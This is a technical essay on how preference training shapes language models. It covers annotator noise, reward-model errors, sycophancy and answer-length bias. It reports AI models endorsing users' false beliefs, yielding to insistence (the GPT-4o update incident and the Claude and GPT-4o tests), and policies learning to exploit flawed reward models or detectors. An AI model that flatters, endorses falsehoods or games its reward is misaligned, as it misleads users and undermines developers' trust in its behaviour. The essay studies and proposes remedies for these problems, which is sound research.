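The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, offers a respectable case for exaggerating majorities on purpose. It assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under those premises, a majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

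Slocum and colleagues, who designed SPL to protect minority preferences, concede that following the majority can correct random errors. They suggest that such errors may partly explain why SPL's quality falls at high values of α. They did not test this explanation, but the logic is sound. For example, if the 10% who chose the demeaning joke all clicked the wrong button, preference matching would still train the model to produce that joke sometimes, even though nobody preferred it.

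The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The same applies to flattery if the plain answer is right and 60% of annotators choose the flattering one. Adding annotators then makes the wrong answer more likely to win the majority, and a small β makes the model give that answer nearly every time.

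Real data presumably contain both kinds of pair. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on 90% of pairs, but only 40% of the time on the other 10%, where they share a bias. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the matched policy is wrong 24% of the time and the standard policy at β = 0.1 about 10%. In this example, standard training makes fewer errors overall as long as the shared bias affects less than about a third of pairs. But almost all of its errors fall on those pairs, where it is wrong 98% of the time, compared with 60% for the matched policy. That may be acceptable to a developer who can find the biased cases and fix them separately, but not to one who doesn't know they exist.

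Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, prove a version of the theorem that allows for some questions misleading most voters. If voters tend to be competent more often than not, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, though they never become infallible.

Annotators may satisfy neither of Condorcet's premises, even if they never see each other's choices. Votes that don't influence each other can still be wrong together when they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, ways of thinking, and conditions such as noise or heat. Annotators read the same two answers, so they all see any flattery in them, and they usually follow the same instructions.

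Annotators' errors may be independent of each other if we look only at pairs with the same common cause of error, such as pairs in which one answer flatters. But annotators may be wrong more often than right on those pairs, in which case the competence premise fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a fundamental tension between the independence and competence premises, and it is the main weakness of the denoising argument when annotators share a bias.

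The theorem also requires one of the answers to be correct. Some critics doubt that political choices meet this condition, and Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this depends partly on the question. Asking British voters whether they prefer to stay in the European Union is different from asking whether membership is better for the country. Annotation questions also differ this way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, and other people's votes can do little to correct a response to that question. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. That question has a factual answer even on matters of taste, so averaging several estimates makes sense.

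Developers sometimes denoise the data before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce several votes on a pair to one majority label. With three annotators per pair, this turns a 60% preference for flattery into 65% of labels and a 10% preference for the joke into 2.8%. With five, the figures are 68% and 0.9%. Preference matching would then reproduce these altered shares, so a developer who chooses preference matching to protect minority opinions has to keep the individual votes.

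### How much disagreement is noise

The denoising argument depends on the claim that disagreement is mostly error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) contrasts noise, which comes from mistakes, with signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences, but indifference fits neither category well. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms, neither of which anyone strongly prefers. The near-even vote between them is random, but no one has made a mistake, and a model has no reason to use one of the words nearly all the time. Hard optimization can remove this harmless variety along with the errors.

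The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests an error rate of roughly 20%, if each person has a settled preference on every pair and chooses against it at random with probability e. The chance of making the same choice twice is then (1 − e)² + e², which equals 68% when e is 20%.

The same model shows what correcting for error would do to the two examples. If a true share t of people prefer a feature, the observed share is t × (1 − e) + (1 − t) × e, so

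t = (observed share − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

With e at 20%, the true share for flattery is 67%, up from the observed 60%. For the joke, the formula gives a negative number, because errors at this rate would produce more than the 10% of votes it received even if nobody liked it. Random error pulls votes toward 50/50, so removing it makes a shared bias look stronger. Plausible amounts of error can account for a small minority but not a large one, since error alone would have to affect 40% of judgments to turn unanimous preferences into a 60/40 vote.

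However, the error rate is probably not 20% on every pair. Participants repeated 17 of the 29 choices (59%) they had first described as slight preferences, and 34 of the other 46 (74%). These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but they are consistent with people wavering most when the answers seem nearly equal. Researchers could easily collect better data, but few do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics reported whether annotators agreed with themselves over time.

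Researchers more often measure whether annotators agree with each other. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of annotators picked the same answer 72% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.57 for one annotator's grade and, on a related measure, 0.80 for a panel's average. So averaging removes much of the random variation. But these statistics measure agreement rather than correctness, so a panel that consistently falls for flattery would also score well.

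*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who reread the material agreed with others more often, while those who went back and forth between reading the two answers at least twice agreed less often. This fits the idea that some disagreement is noise from carelessness or indecision, though harder pairs could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement.

Other evidence makes it difficult to treat most disagreement this way. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in one dataset and 15% in the other. Random slips could account for some of these, but people who can't tell two answers apart are unlikely to strongly prefer either one. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth of the disagreements they examined. When someone asks a model to pretend to be a database server, for instance, one annotator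 may want a description and another a simulated command prompt. A majority vote selects the more popular reading of the request, which may not be what the person who made it intended.

Inconsistency may not be symmetrical either. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated near-identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The median annotator did so on 56% of such pairs, but that figure gives an annotator with one or two pairs as much weight as an annotator with many. The rate over all pairs was 20%. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In a separate dataset, less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average, so their inconsistency did not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues still expect aggregation to work when annotators understand the criteria in the same way, have stable views and can express them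 through the form. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet those conditions.

Automated estimates do not settle how many preference labels are mistakes. The algorithm in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer as noisy and 47.8% of those in SHP, another human preference dataset. This range suggests that no single figure will hold for preference data in general. A flagged label also may not be a mistake, since an algorithm could mistake a sincere minority preference for noise.

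This evidence supports denoising lopsided votes on questions that have a better answer, but gives much less support for turning a 60/40 split into near-unanimity. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with an adjustable setting between population-proportional outputs and the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. A developer could choose the setting based on how much error the data seem to contain. If error varies from prompt to prompt, however, one setting for the whole dataset will be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others.

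### What the idealized optima leave out

The rates in the tables assume that the reward model accurately predicts the share of annotators who prefer each answer. But Padmakumar and colleagues note that preference datasets conventionally contain only one annotator's choice per pair. A reward model that fitted each choice perfectly would predict that all annotators agree with it, so preference matching would give the chosen answer every time, as reward maximization would.

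Reward models avoid this to the extent that they learn from similar pairs. If flattering answers win 60% of comparisons across thousands of prompts, a reward model can learn that flattery adds about 0.41 to the reward, even with a single vote on each pair. An isolated labeling mistake has little influence because it isn't tied to a recurring feature. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes the same distinction between systematic variation, which a model can learn, and random variation, which it can't. Shared biases are systematic, so they are easy to learn. Shapira and colleagues show how a systematic bias in the labels becomes a bias in the reward, although their analysis doesn't account for limited data or limited model capacity.

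In practice the learned shares can be quite wrong. Padmakumar and colleagues tested a popular open reward model on 150 pairs, using three annotators' estimates of how many people in ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The latter correlation was only 0.25 when the prompts came from datasets the model had not trained on. Across all prompts with several correct answers, the predicted share was off by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding simulated judgments from a larger language model to the training reduced this to 23 points.

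The human estimates were rough, since three people were guessing at the preferences of others. The test also covered only one small reward model. Even so, an error of that size would matter for preference matching, which reproduces the reward model's preference shares rather than the annotators'. The error is probably largest on open-ended prompts, where proportional answers would be most useful.

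Under hard optimization, the policy depends heavily on which answer scores higher and less on the size of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on all the individual votes in one dataset, it gave its favored answer an average 58% chance of winning on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, optimizing at β = 0.1 turns a 58% prediction into a policy that gives the favored answer 96% of the time. Some of what looks like an amplified human bias may therefore start as a small, arbitrary preference in the reward model.

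Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalize to new answers, new prompts and a wider population of users than the annotators. It can fail at each of these separately. For example, a reward model might accurately learn the annotators' taste for flattery from casual conversations, then apply it to medical questions, where the same annotators would have preferred a blunt answer. Even with exact preference matching, the resulting model would then flatter users on medical questions more often than the annotators prefer.

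Early stopping affects the two opening cases differently. Under standard training at β = 0.1, flattery would normally climb from 30% toward 96%, so a developer could stop training when it reached 60%. The joke would start at 5% and fall, so no stopping point would bring it to the annotators' 10%.

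## Sycophancy

Sycophancy, narrowly defined, is endorsing a false belief that the user has signaled. For example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising and says they think it does, and the model agrees. The definition excludes mistakes the model would have made without the hint. Not everyone uses the word this way. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy and finds that current research doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers. The narrow definition misses much ordinary flattery, but it makes alignment objectives easier to judge because the right rate is zero.

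### Evidence that people reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features predicted annotators' choices on new pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

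No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But even a 56/44 preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, which standard training at β = 0.1 would turn into 92% agreement if the reference model were neutral and the answers were otherwise equal. The answers usually aren't equal, since endorsing a falsehood makes an answer less truthful.

To test that conflict, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed convincingly. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored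 the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. The comparison favored agreement, because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections were not selected this way. The results therefore show that a persuasive falsehood can be preferred to a correction, but not how often this happens in ordinary preference data.

Optimizing against the same reward model had mixed effects. In one test, the user asked about a poem but credited it to the wrong poet. Models repeated this mistake less often when the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, but more often as reinforcement learning progressed. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed too.

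The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

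The users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no dedicated test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. User ratings were a poor safeguard because they were biased toward the sycophancy that testing needed to catch. A diversity-preserving objective would not have removed that bias, since it would have trained the model on the same altered reward.

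Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers than when an outsider does, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, and so did Anthropic's crowdworkers. The GPT-4o episode fits this conjecture, but the update changed too many other things to be a test of it.

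### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimization increases a model's sycophancy and when it reduces it. They use β for the reciprocal of the KL weight, but the formulas below keep β as the KL weight itself, so a small β still means strong optimization.

Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let each answer have the weight w = exp(reward ÷ β). Standard training multiplies each answer's reference probability by w and divides by Z, the average weight over the reference model's answers. The trained model's agreement rate is therefore the reference model's average of A × w, divided by Z. Subtracting the reference model's own agreement rate gives

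change in agreement rate = covariance of A and w ÷ Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have higher weights on average than correcting ones. Since A is either 0 or 1, the formula becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀) ÷ Z

where p is the reference model's agreement rate and w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its facts is nearly immune, because p is close to zero. This is right for weak optimization but too optimistic for hard optimization. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 preference for agreement would raise the rate from 1% to 37%.

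When β is large, w is approximately 1 + reward ÷ β and Z is approximately 1, so

change ≈ p × (1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) ÷ β

When optimization is weak, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher mean reward. Raising β further makes the change smaller but does not reverse it.

The mixed-pair bias connects the difference in mean reward to the annotators' preferences. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer is converted into log-odds. The bias is the average of these log-odds, weighted by how often the reference model produces each pair. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model, the bias equals the difference in mean reward. If they don't, the two can have opposite signs, and Shapira and colleagues construct an example with a bias of +0.32 and a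 reward difference of −0.07. They also prove that the signs must match when the bias is large enough relative to the reward model's error.

The bias is an average of log-odds, not votes, so it can be negative even when most annotators prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are subtle and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so blatant that only one annotator in 1,000 would choose it. Agreement wins 54% of the votes. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the subtle answers and −6.91 for the blatant ones, which average to −0.33, so weak optimization reduces agreement.

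Weak optimization slightly reduces agreement with the user, but strong optimization increases it. If the reference model agrees half the time, the trained model agrees 49.7% of the time at β = 10, 57% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. Weak optimization mainly removes blatantly sycophantic answers. Once those are gone, stronger optimization keeps moving probability from corrections to subtly sycophantic answers. The majority threshold in the previous section avoided this complication because it gave every answer of one type the same score.

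The reversal can also go the other way. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which corrections score poorly on average but a few score very high, so weak optimization increases agreement and hard optimization nearly eliminates it. In both examples, the effect of weak optimization depends on the average score of each type of answer, while the effect of hard optimization depends on the highest scores. Such differences could partly explain the mixed results with Claude 2's reward model, though nobody has checked.

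### How often reward models favor agreement

To measure how common these reward differences are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's previous one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to prioritize accuracy. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. The answers generated to support the user had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

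This is fairly good evidence that reward models often favor agreement, but the exact rate is less certain. The two instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as the position they took, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also test something other than false beliefs, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

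They then checked whether the scores predicted behavior, using best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing N made the selected answer sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The classification held even though these answers came from a different language model than the answers used to classify the prompts. However, the same reward model classified the prompts and selected the answers, so the experiment supports the link from rewards to behavior but not from annotators to rewards.

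In a comparison of two public versions of a Llama 3 model, sycophancy was higher after reinforcement learning than before it. Sycophancy can rise even if rewards favor correction on most prompts, because a few large increases can outweigh many small decreases.

### What a softer objective does to sycophancy

A softer objective limits the damage on prompts where the reward favors agreement, but it also gives up improvement on prompts where the reward favors the truth. Suppose the reference model endorses the user's false belief 30% of the time on every prompt. On 35% of prompts, 60% of annotators prefer agreement, and on the other 65%, only 20% do. If all agreeing answers to a prompt have one score and all corrections another, the agreement rates are:

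| | Prompts where most annotators prefer agreement | Prompts where most prefer correction | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Standard training, β = 10 | 31% | 27% | 28% |
| Standard training, β = 1 | 39% | 10% | 20% |
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | 96% | under 0.0001% | 34% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 20% | 34% |

Standard training at β = 0.1 and preference matching produce the same overall rate of sycophancy. The standard model is sycophantic almost exclusively on prompts where most annotators prefer agreement with the user, while the matched model also endorses one in five false beliefs on the other prompts.

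As in the flattery example, β = 1 does best here only because the reference model has a fairly low rate. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy by staying close to the reference model therefore needs to know how sycophantic that model is.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from before any fine-tuning to final release. Before fine-tuning, every model was already swayed by claims in the prompt, and more by a professor's claim than by an unreliable stranger's. Keeping a model close to the reference model can't remove a habit that the reference model learned from its original training text.

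The tendency to give in to objections develops differently during training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the models without fine-tuning mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers and normally produces the reference model. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo 2. A large β would therefore have preserved more of the behavior in Tülu 3 and limited the increase in OLMo 2.

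These results also complicate the usual measure of sycophancy, which is how often a hint changes the model's answer. An answer changes only if the hint shifts the log-odds by more than the original answer's lead, and Yao and colleagues found that training after the initial stage made those leads two to twenty times as large. A confident model can therefore look resistant to hints even when they shift its log-odds as much as a less confident model's.

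A model trained with a diversity-preserving objective can look no more sycophantic than a DPO model on one measure and clearly more so on another. At a global temperature of 2, SPL would in theory halve both the correct answer's lead in log-odds and the effect of a hint on that lead, so the most probable answer would change on the same questions as under DPO. The rate of wrong sampled answers would differ, however. If there are two options, the correct one leads by 4 under DPO, and a hint reduces that lead by 2, DPO would give the wrong answer 2% of the time without the hint and 12% with it. SPL would give it 12% of the time without the hint and 27% with it.

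### A penalty on agreement

Instead of weakening the whole reward, a developer can correct the part that favors agreement. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the standard optimum, in KL divergence, that endorses false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. They prove that there is exactly one. Training reaches it by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief, where

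λ = β × ln(w₁ ÷ w₀)

or zero if that is negative. When all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, λ is simply the difference between the scores. For a 60/40 vote, that is 0.41.

The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing answers or among corrections, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about writing well. In the table's example at β = 0.1, the penalty would lower agreement from 96% to 30% on the first group of prompts and leave the second group near zero. The overall rate would be about 11%, well below every overall rate in the table. Lowering agreement on the first group below the reference model's rate takes a larger penalty.

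Reducing agreement to 1% on those prompts takes a penalty of 0.78 under standard training at β = 0.1, but about 5.0 under preference matching. Softer objectives respond less to every difference in reward, including those a developer adds on purpose.

The main difficulty with the penalty is that it needs a detector that can tell during training whether the user has signaled a false belief and whether the answer endorses it. Without the check for falsehood, the model would learn to contradict users who are right. Endorsement is hard to detect when the answer frames facts selectively or leaves a premise unchallenged, and a model trained against a flawed detector may learn to exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their minimal version of the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

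Some evidence suggests that a sycophancy detector should look inside the model. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) tests whether three proposed kinds of sycophancy can be told apart in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text was right 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activations separated the three kinds perfectly from layer 14 onward. But telling kinds of sycophancy apart is a different task from telling sycophancy from honest agreement, and good separation in a fixed model might not last once training penalizes sycophancy.

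### When diversity comes from agreeing with everyone

Sycophancy can also make a model look diverse. Mixed-pair bias is a preference for whatever the user believes, not for one side of a debate, so it can be positive for two users with opposite beliefs.

Suppose half of users believe a claim and half believe its opposite, and 60% of annotators prefer an answer that agrees with the user, whichever side the user takes. With a neutral reference model, a model trained the standard way at β = 0.1 agrees with the user 98% of the time, and one trained with preference matching agrees 60% of the time. Across all users, both models support each side in half of their answers, so the overall split doesn't show how often either model agrees with the user.

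The same problem affects comparisons with public opinion. Suppose each person in the imagined survey on income inequality tells a model which policy they favor. If the model endorses each person's choice, its answers will match the survey perfectly, even though no one hears a view other than their own.

Entropy makes the distinction precise:

entropy over all answers = average entropy for a given user view + mutual information between user view and answer

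Mutual information measures how much knowing the user's view helps predict the answer. In the echoing model, it accounts for all of the entropy in the answers. A test of diversity should therefore first sample many answers to one fixed prompt, as Slocum and colleagues did with political statements. It should then repeat the question with different user views attached to see whether the answers change to match them.

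Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this happens in deployed chatbots. Their argument is consistent with a 2025 finding by Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), that models validated both sides of moral conflicts, depending on whose perspective they were given. But Vishwarupe and colleagues overstate the case by treating amplification as the automatic result of training on biased preferences. The theory they rely on predicts less sycophancy on any prompt where the reward favors correction.

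### Should models surface disagreement?

As a remedy, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a model show disagreement within the conversation. It should present a contested view as one of several, point out what conflicts with the user's claim, and change its position only for a reason. They call a well-founded change of position "repair".

Explaining several opinions in one answer has an advantage over output diversity. Someone who asks a question once sees one answer, so a policy that spreads its probability over four opinions shows that person only one. An answer that explains all four shows them to everyone who asks, and a model could give nearly the same explanation every time. If annotators rewarded such answers, ordinary reward maximization would produce them.

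To see how current models behave, they wrote 198 two-turn conversations in which a user makes a claim about a subject such as health, money or relationships, then insists on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's position in 73% of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of the 100 it was tested on. Of Claude's replies that changed position, human coders judged 18% to be principled, 49% to be capitulation and the rest to be mixed. For GPT-4o, they judged 11% to be principled, 62% to be capitulation and the rest to be mixed.

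The study is better evidence that these models often yield to insistence than of how often they are wrong to yield, because the 73% does not measure sycophancy in the narrow sense. By design, a third of the users' claims were broadly correct, such as a plan to document work outside one's job description and take it to HR, and moving toward a user who is right may be an improvement. The coding rules also counted ambiguous cases as capitulation, which raises the figure, although the paper describes it as a lower bound.

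A more basic problem is that the proposed measure, the Pluralistic Repair Score, could reward false balance on settled factual questions. It multiplies separate ratings for marking the limits of a view, naming the conflict, and holding or changing position for good reasons, so a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. One of the test users says that vaccines cause autism and asks the model to confirm it. A model that firmly said no and cited the evidence would score zero unless it also acknowledged the limits of its perspective. That requirement makes sense for a question such as whether voting should be mandatory.

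Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves warn against using the score as a training objective, because a model could learn to add an empty "some people disagree" to everything or to refuse to update when a user supplies decisive evidence. They also suggest changes to the chat interface, including a label that shows whether the model revised its answer because of new evidence or because of the user's preference. The label would require a reliable way to tell the two apart, which they expect to be difficult for automated judges.

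## Length and formatting

Preference training tends to make answers longer. Early studies, mostly from 2023 and 2024, found that annotators and reward models favored longer answers even after controlling for quality, and that both RLHF and DPO increased length, as Raheja and Pochhi summarize. In DPO, the model learns to write more if the chosen answers are usually longer than the rejected ones.

Length and formatting are harder to judge than sycophancy because the right amount is not zero. A list suits a recipe better than it suits a letter of condolence. The natural standard is the length and formatting people prefer when the content stays the same.

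### Where reward models and people differ

Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewritten pairs, in which one answer has more of a feature than the other, to compare people with four public reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The reward models disagreed with the majority view among three people in 39.4% of cases. People preferred the longer answer in 34% of pairs, compared with 60% for the reward models. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 21% of pairs, compared with 48% for the reward models. The reward models also chose vague answers far more often than people did.

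With lists, by contrast, the reward models favored the structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. With flattery, people split about evenly, and the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did. But three commercial language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time, which matters to any developer who replaces annotators with such judges.

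The gap between these preference rates is better evidence of bias than the 39.4%, because on flattery the reward models and people had similar rates but still disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement figures also imply that all three people made the same choice on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a majority. Choosing between the two answers at random would produce one in four, though people could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Some of the disagreement between the models and people is therefore noise in the human votes. But noise pulls a rate toward 50%, so people probably dislike padding more than the 34% suggests.

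Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. On average, people slightly disliked the features, while the reward models favored them. This difference in sign matters more than the difference in magnitude, which Bharadwaj and colleagues describe by calling the features nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences.

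To find out why, they examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms may also show more expertise, so a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves and keep rewarding them when the expertise is the same. The jargon figures fit this explanation, since the reward models' 48% is much closer to the 54% in the training data than to people's 21% in the controlled pairs.

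Preference matching does not correct this error, because it matches the policy to the reward model. Suppose a policy had to choose between the two versions of each answer in the length test, and the reference model favored neither. With a very small β, the policy would write the longer version in 60% of cases. Matching would bring the odds of each choice closer to even, but it could not lower the overall rate to 34%, the share of cases in which people preferred the longer version.

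### From a preference for lists to a policy

With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the formula for two answers turns the 65.5% preference for structure into 99.8% structured answers, while preference matching keeps the share at 65.5%.

Real training usually shifts formatting less than the first figure suggests, because it stops before reaching the optimum and the reference model has formatting habits of its own. The 65.5% is an average over different kinds of questions. Suppose lists win 90% of the time on half of the prompts, such as requests for instructions, and 41% of the time on the other half. The average is still 65.5%, but a model given standard training at β = 0.1 would use lists almost always on the first half and 2.6% of the time on the second, or about 51% overall. A model trained by matching would use more lists in total, including in 41% of its answers on the second half,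 where most annotators preferred prose. The average may also hide disagreement among annotators about formatting.

### Why an entropy bonus can favor longer answers

The tendency of preference matching to favor types of answer with more versions matters most for length, because long answers have vastly more versions than short ones. Suppose the writer has h nats of free choice at each token, meaning choices that leave the reward unchanged. (A nat is a unit of entropy. Half a nat is as much freedom as choosing among 1.65 equally good tokens.) There are then about exp(h × L) equally good answers of length L, and with an entropy weight of α and no reference model, their total probability is proportional to

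exp(h × L) × exp(reward ÷ α)

If h is 0.5, then 100 extra tokens multiply the total by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. A long answer is no more probable than a short one with the same reward, but there are so many more long answers that the model would almost always write one.

To cancel this, the reward has to fall by α × h for every extra token. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that requires a strong dislike of length unless α is small:

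| Entropy weight, α | Fall in reward needed to offset 100 extra tokens | Annotators who would have to prefer the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (preference matching) | 50 | All but one in 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.1 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 62% |

If the reward did not fall with length, matching would have no optimum, because the total would keep growing as answers got longer. With a limit on length, over 99% of the probability would go to answers within ten tokens of the limit. The reward should drop once a writer runs out of useful things to say. But this requires the reward model to penalize padding heavily enough, and the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested more often rewarded it.

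### What holds length back

The reference model can cancel the effect. It has to divide its own probability among the same variants, so each variant becomes less likely as their number grows. SPL weakens this protection when its entropy weight, α, is larger than β. If the reference model gives two lengths the same total probability and spreads it evenly over the variants, SPL multiplies the odds of the longer answers by

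exp(h × extra tokens × (1 − β ÷ α))

In standard training, α equals β, so the exponent is zero and the number of variants has no effect. With h at 0.5 and 100 extra tokens, raising the global temperature α/β to 1.1 favors the longer answers by a factor of 94, and raising it to 2 favors them by a factor of about 70 billion. Slocum and colleagues did not measure length in their nine comparisons of SPL with DPO. They also trained on a fixed set of answers, which probably gives a model less chance to learn the advantage of longer ones than reinforcement learning would.

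Another remedy is to divide each answer's entropy bonus by its length. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, do this because a model trained without a reference model could otherwise increase the bonus simply by writing more. The division prevents this, but it also undoes preference matching. Among answers of the same length L, the entropy weight is α ÷ L, so the model raises the annotators' odds to the power L ÷ α. With α = 1 and 100-token answers, a 60/40 split among annotators leads the model to pick the majority's answer almost every time, as it would under standard training at β = 0.01.

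The same problem affects methods for training on math and code. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) aims to match a distribution of rewards instead of maximizing reward, and it normalizes by length because answers of up to 8,000 tokens made training unstable. *GFlowRL* (2026), which describes a related method, calls length normalization a mild approximation whose effect vanishes when answers are about equally long. But in FlowRL's formula, the reward is still multiplied by the length when all answers are equally long. For 1,000-token answers, FlowRL's settings correspond to a KL weight of about 0.00007, which is extreme reward maximization. FlowRL still produced more varied solutions than the reward-maximizing methods, presumably because training stopped far from the optimum of this objective.

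Removing the reference model creates problems beyond length. Çağatan and Akgün trained three models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using a length-normalized entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, all three learned to exploit the reward model. A lower learning rate helped the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well with no entropy bonus. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. However, the objective itself has no term that pulls a drifting model back. The KL penalty does this by growing as the model moves away from the reference model, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the model's answers become less probable.

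### Measured answer lengths

Long answers after training may have causes other than an entropy bonus. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), ordinary reward maximization without a KL penalty also pushed answers toward the maximum length, and adding the penalty kept them shorter. Xiao and colleagues' matched Llama model gave long answers, which fits the calculation above, but its answers were also less varied than the standard model's, which the calculation does not predict.

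The most useful comparison uses math problems with checkable answers. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways: with ordinary reinforcement learning, with an added entropy bonus, and with their own method, which gives extra credit to tokens the model wrote while uncertain. Their method produced the longest answers but ended with lower entropy than ordinary training (0.17 against 0.34), so the extra length did not come from more randomness.

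The entropy bonus, as developers usually implement it, may lengthen answers less than the calculation predicts. The calculation uses the entropy of whole answers, which rewards the model for continuing. The version that Cheng and colleagues tested spreads out the probabilities at each token but gives the model no credit for continuing to later tokens that could add more entropy. Çağatan and Akgün added their bonus to the reward for the whole answer, which is why they had to normalize it.

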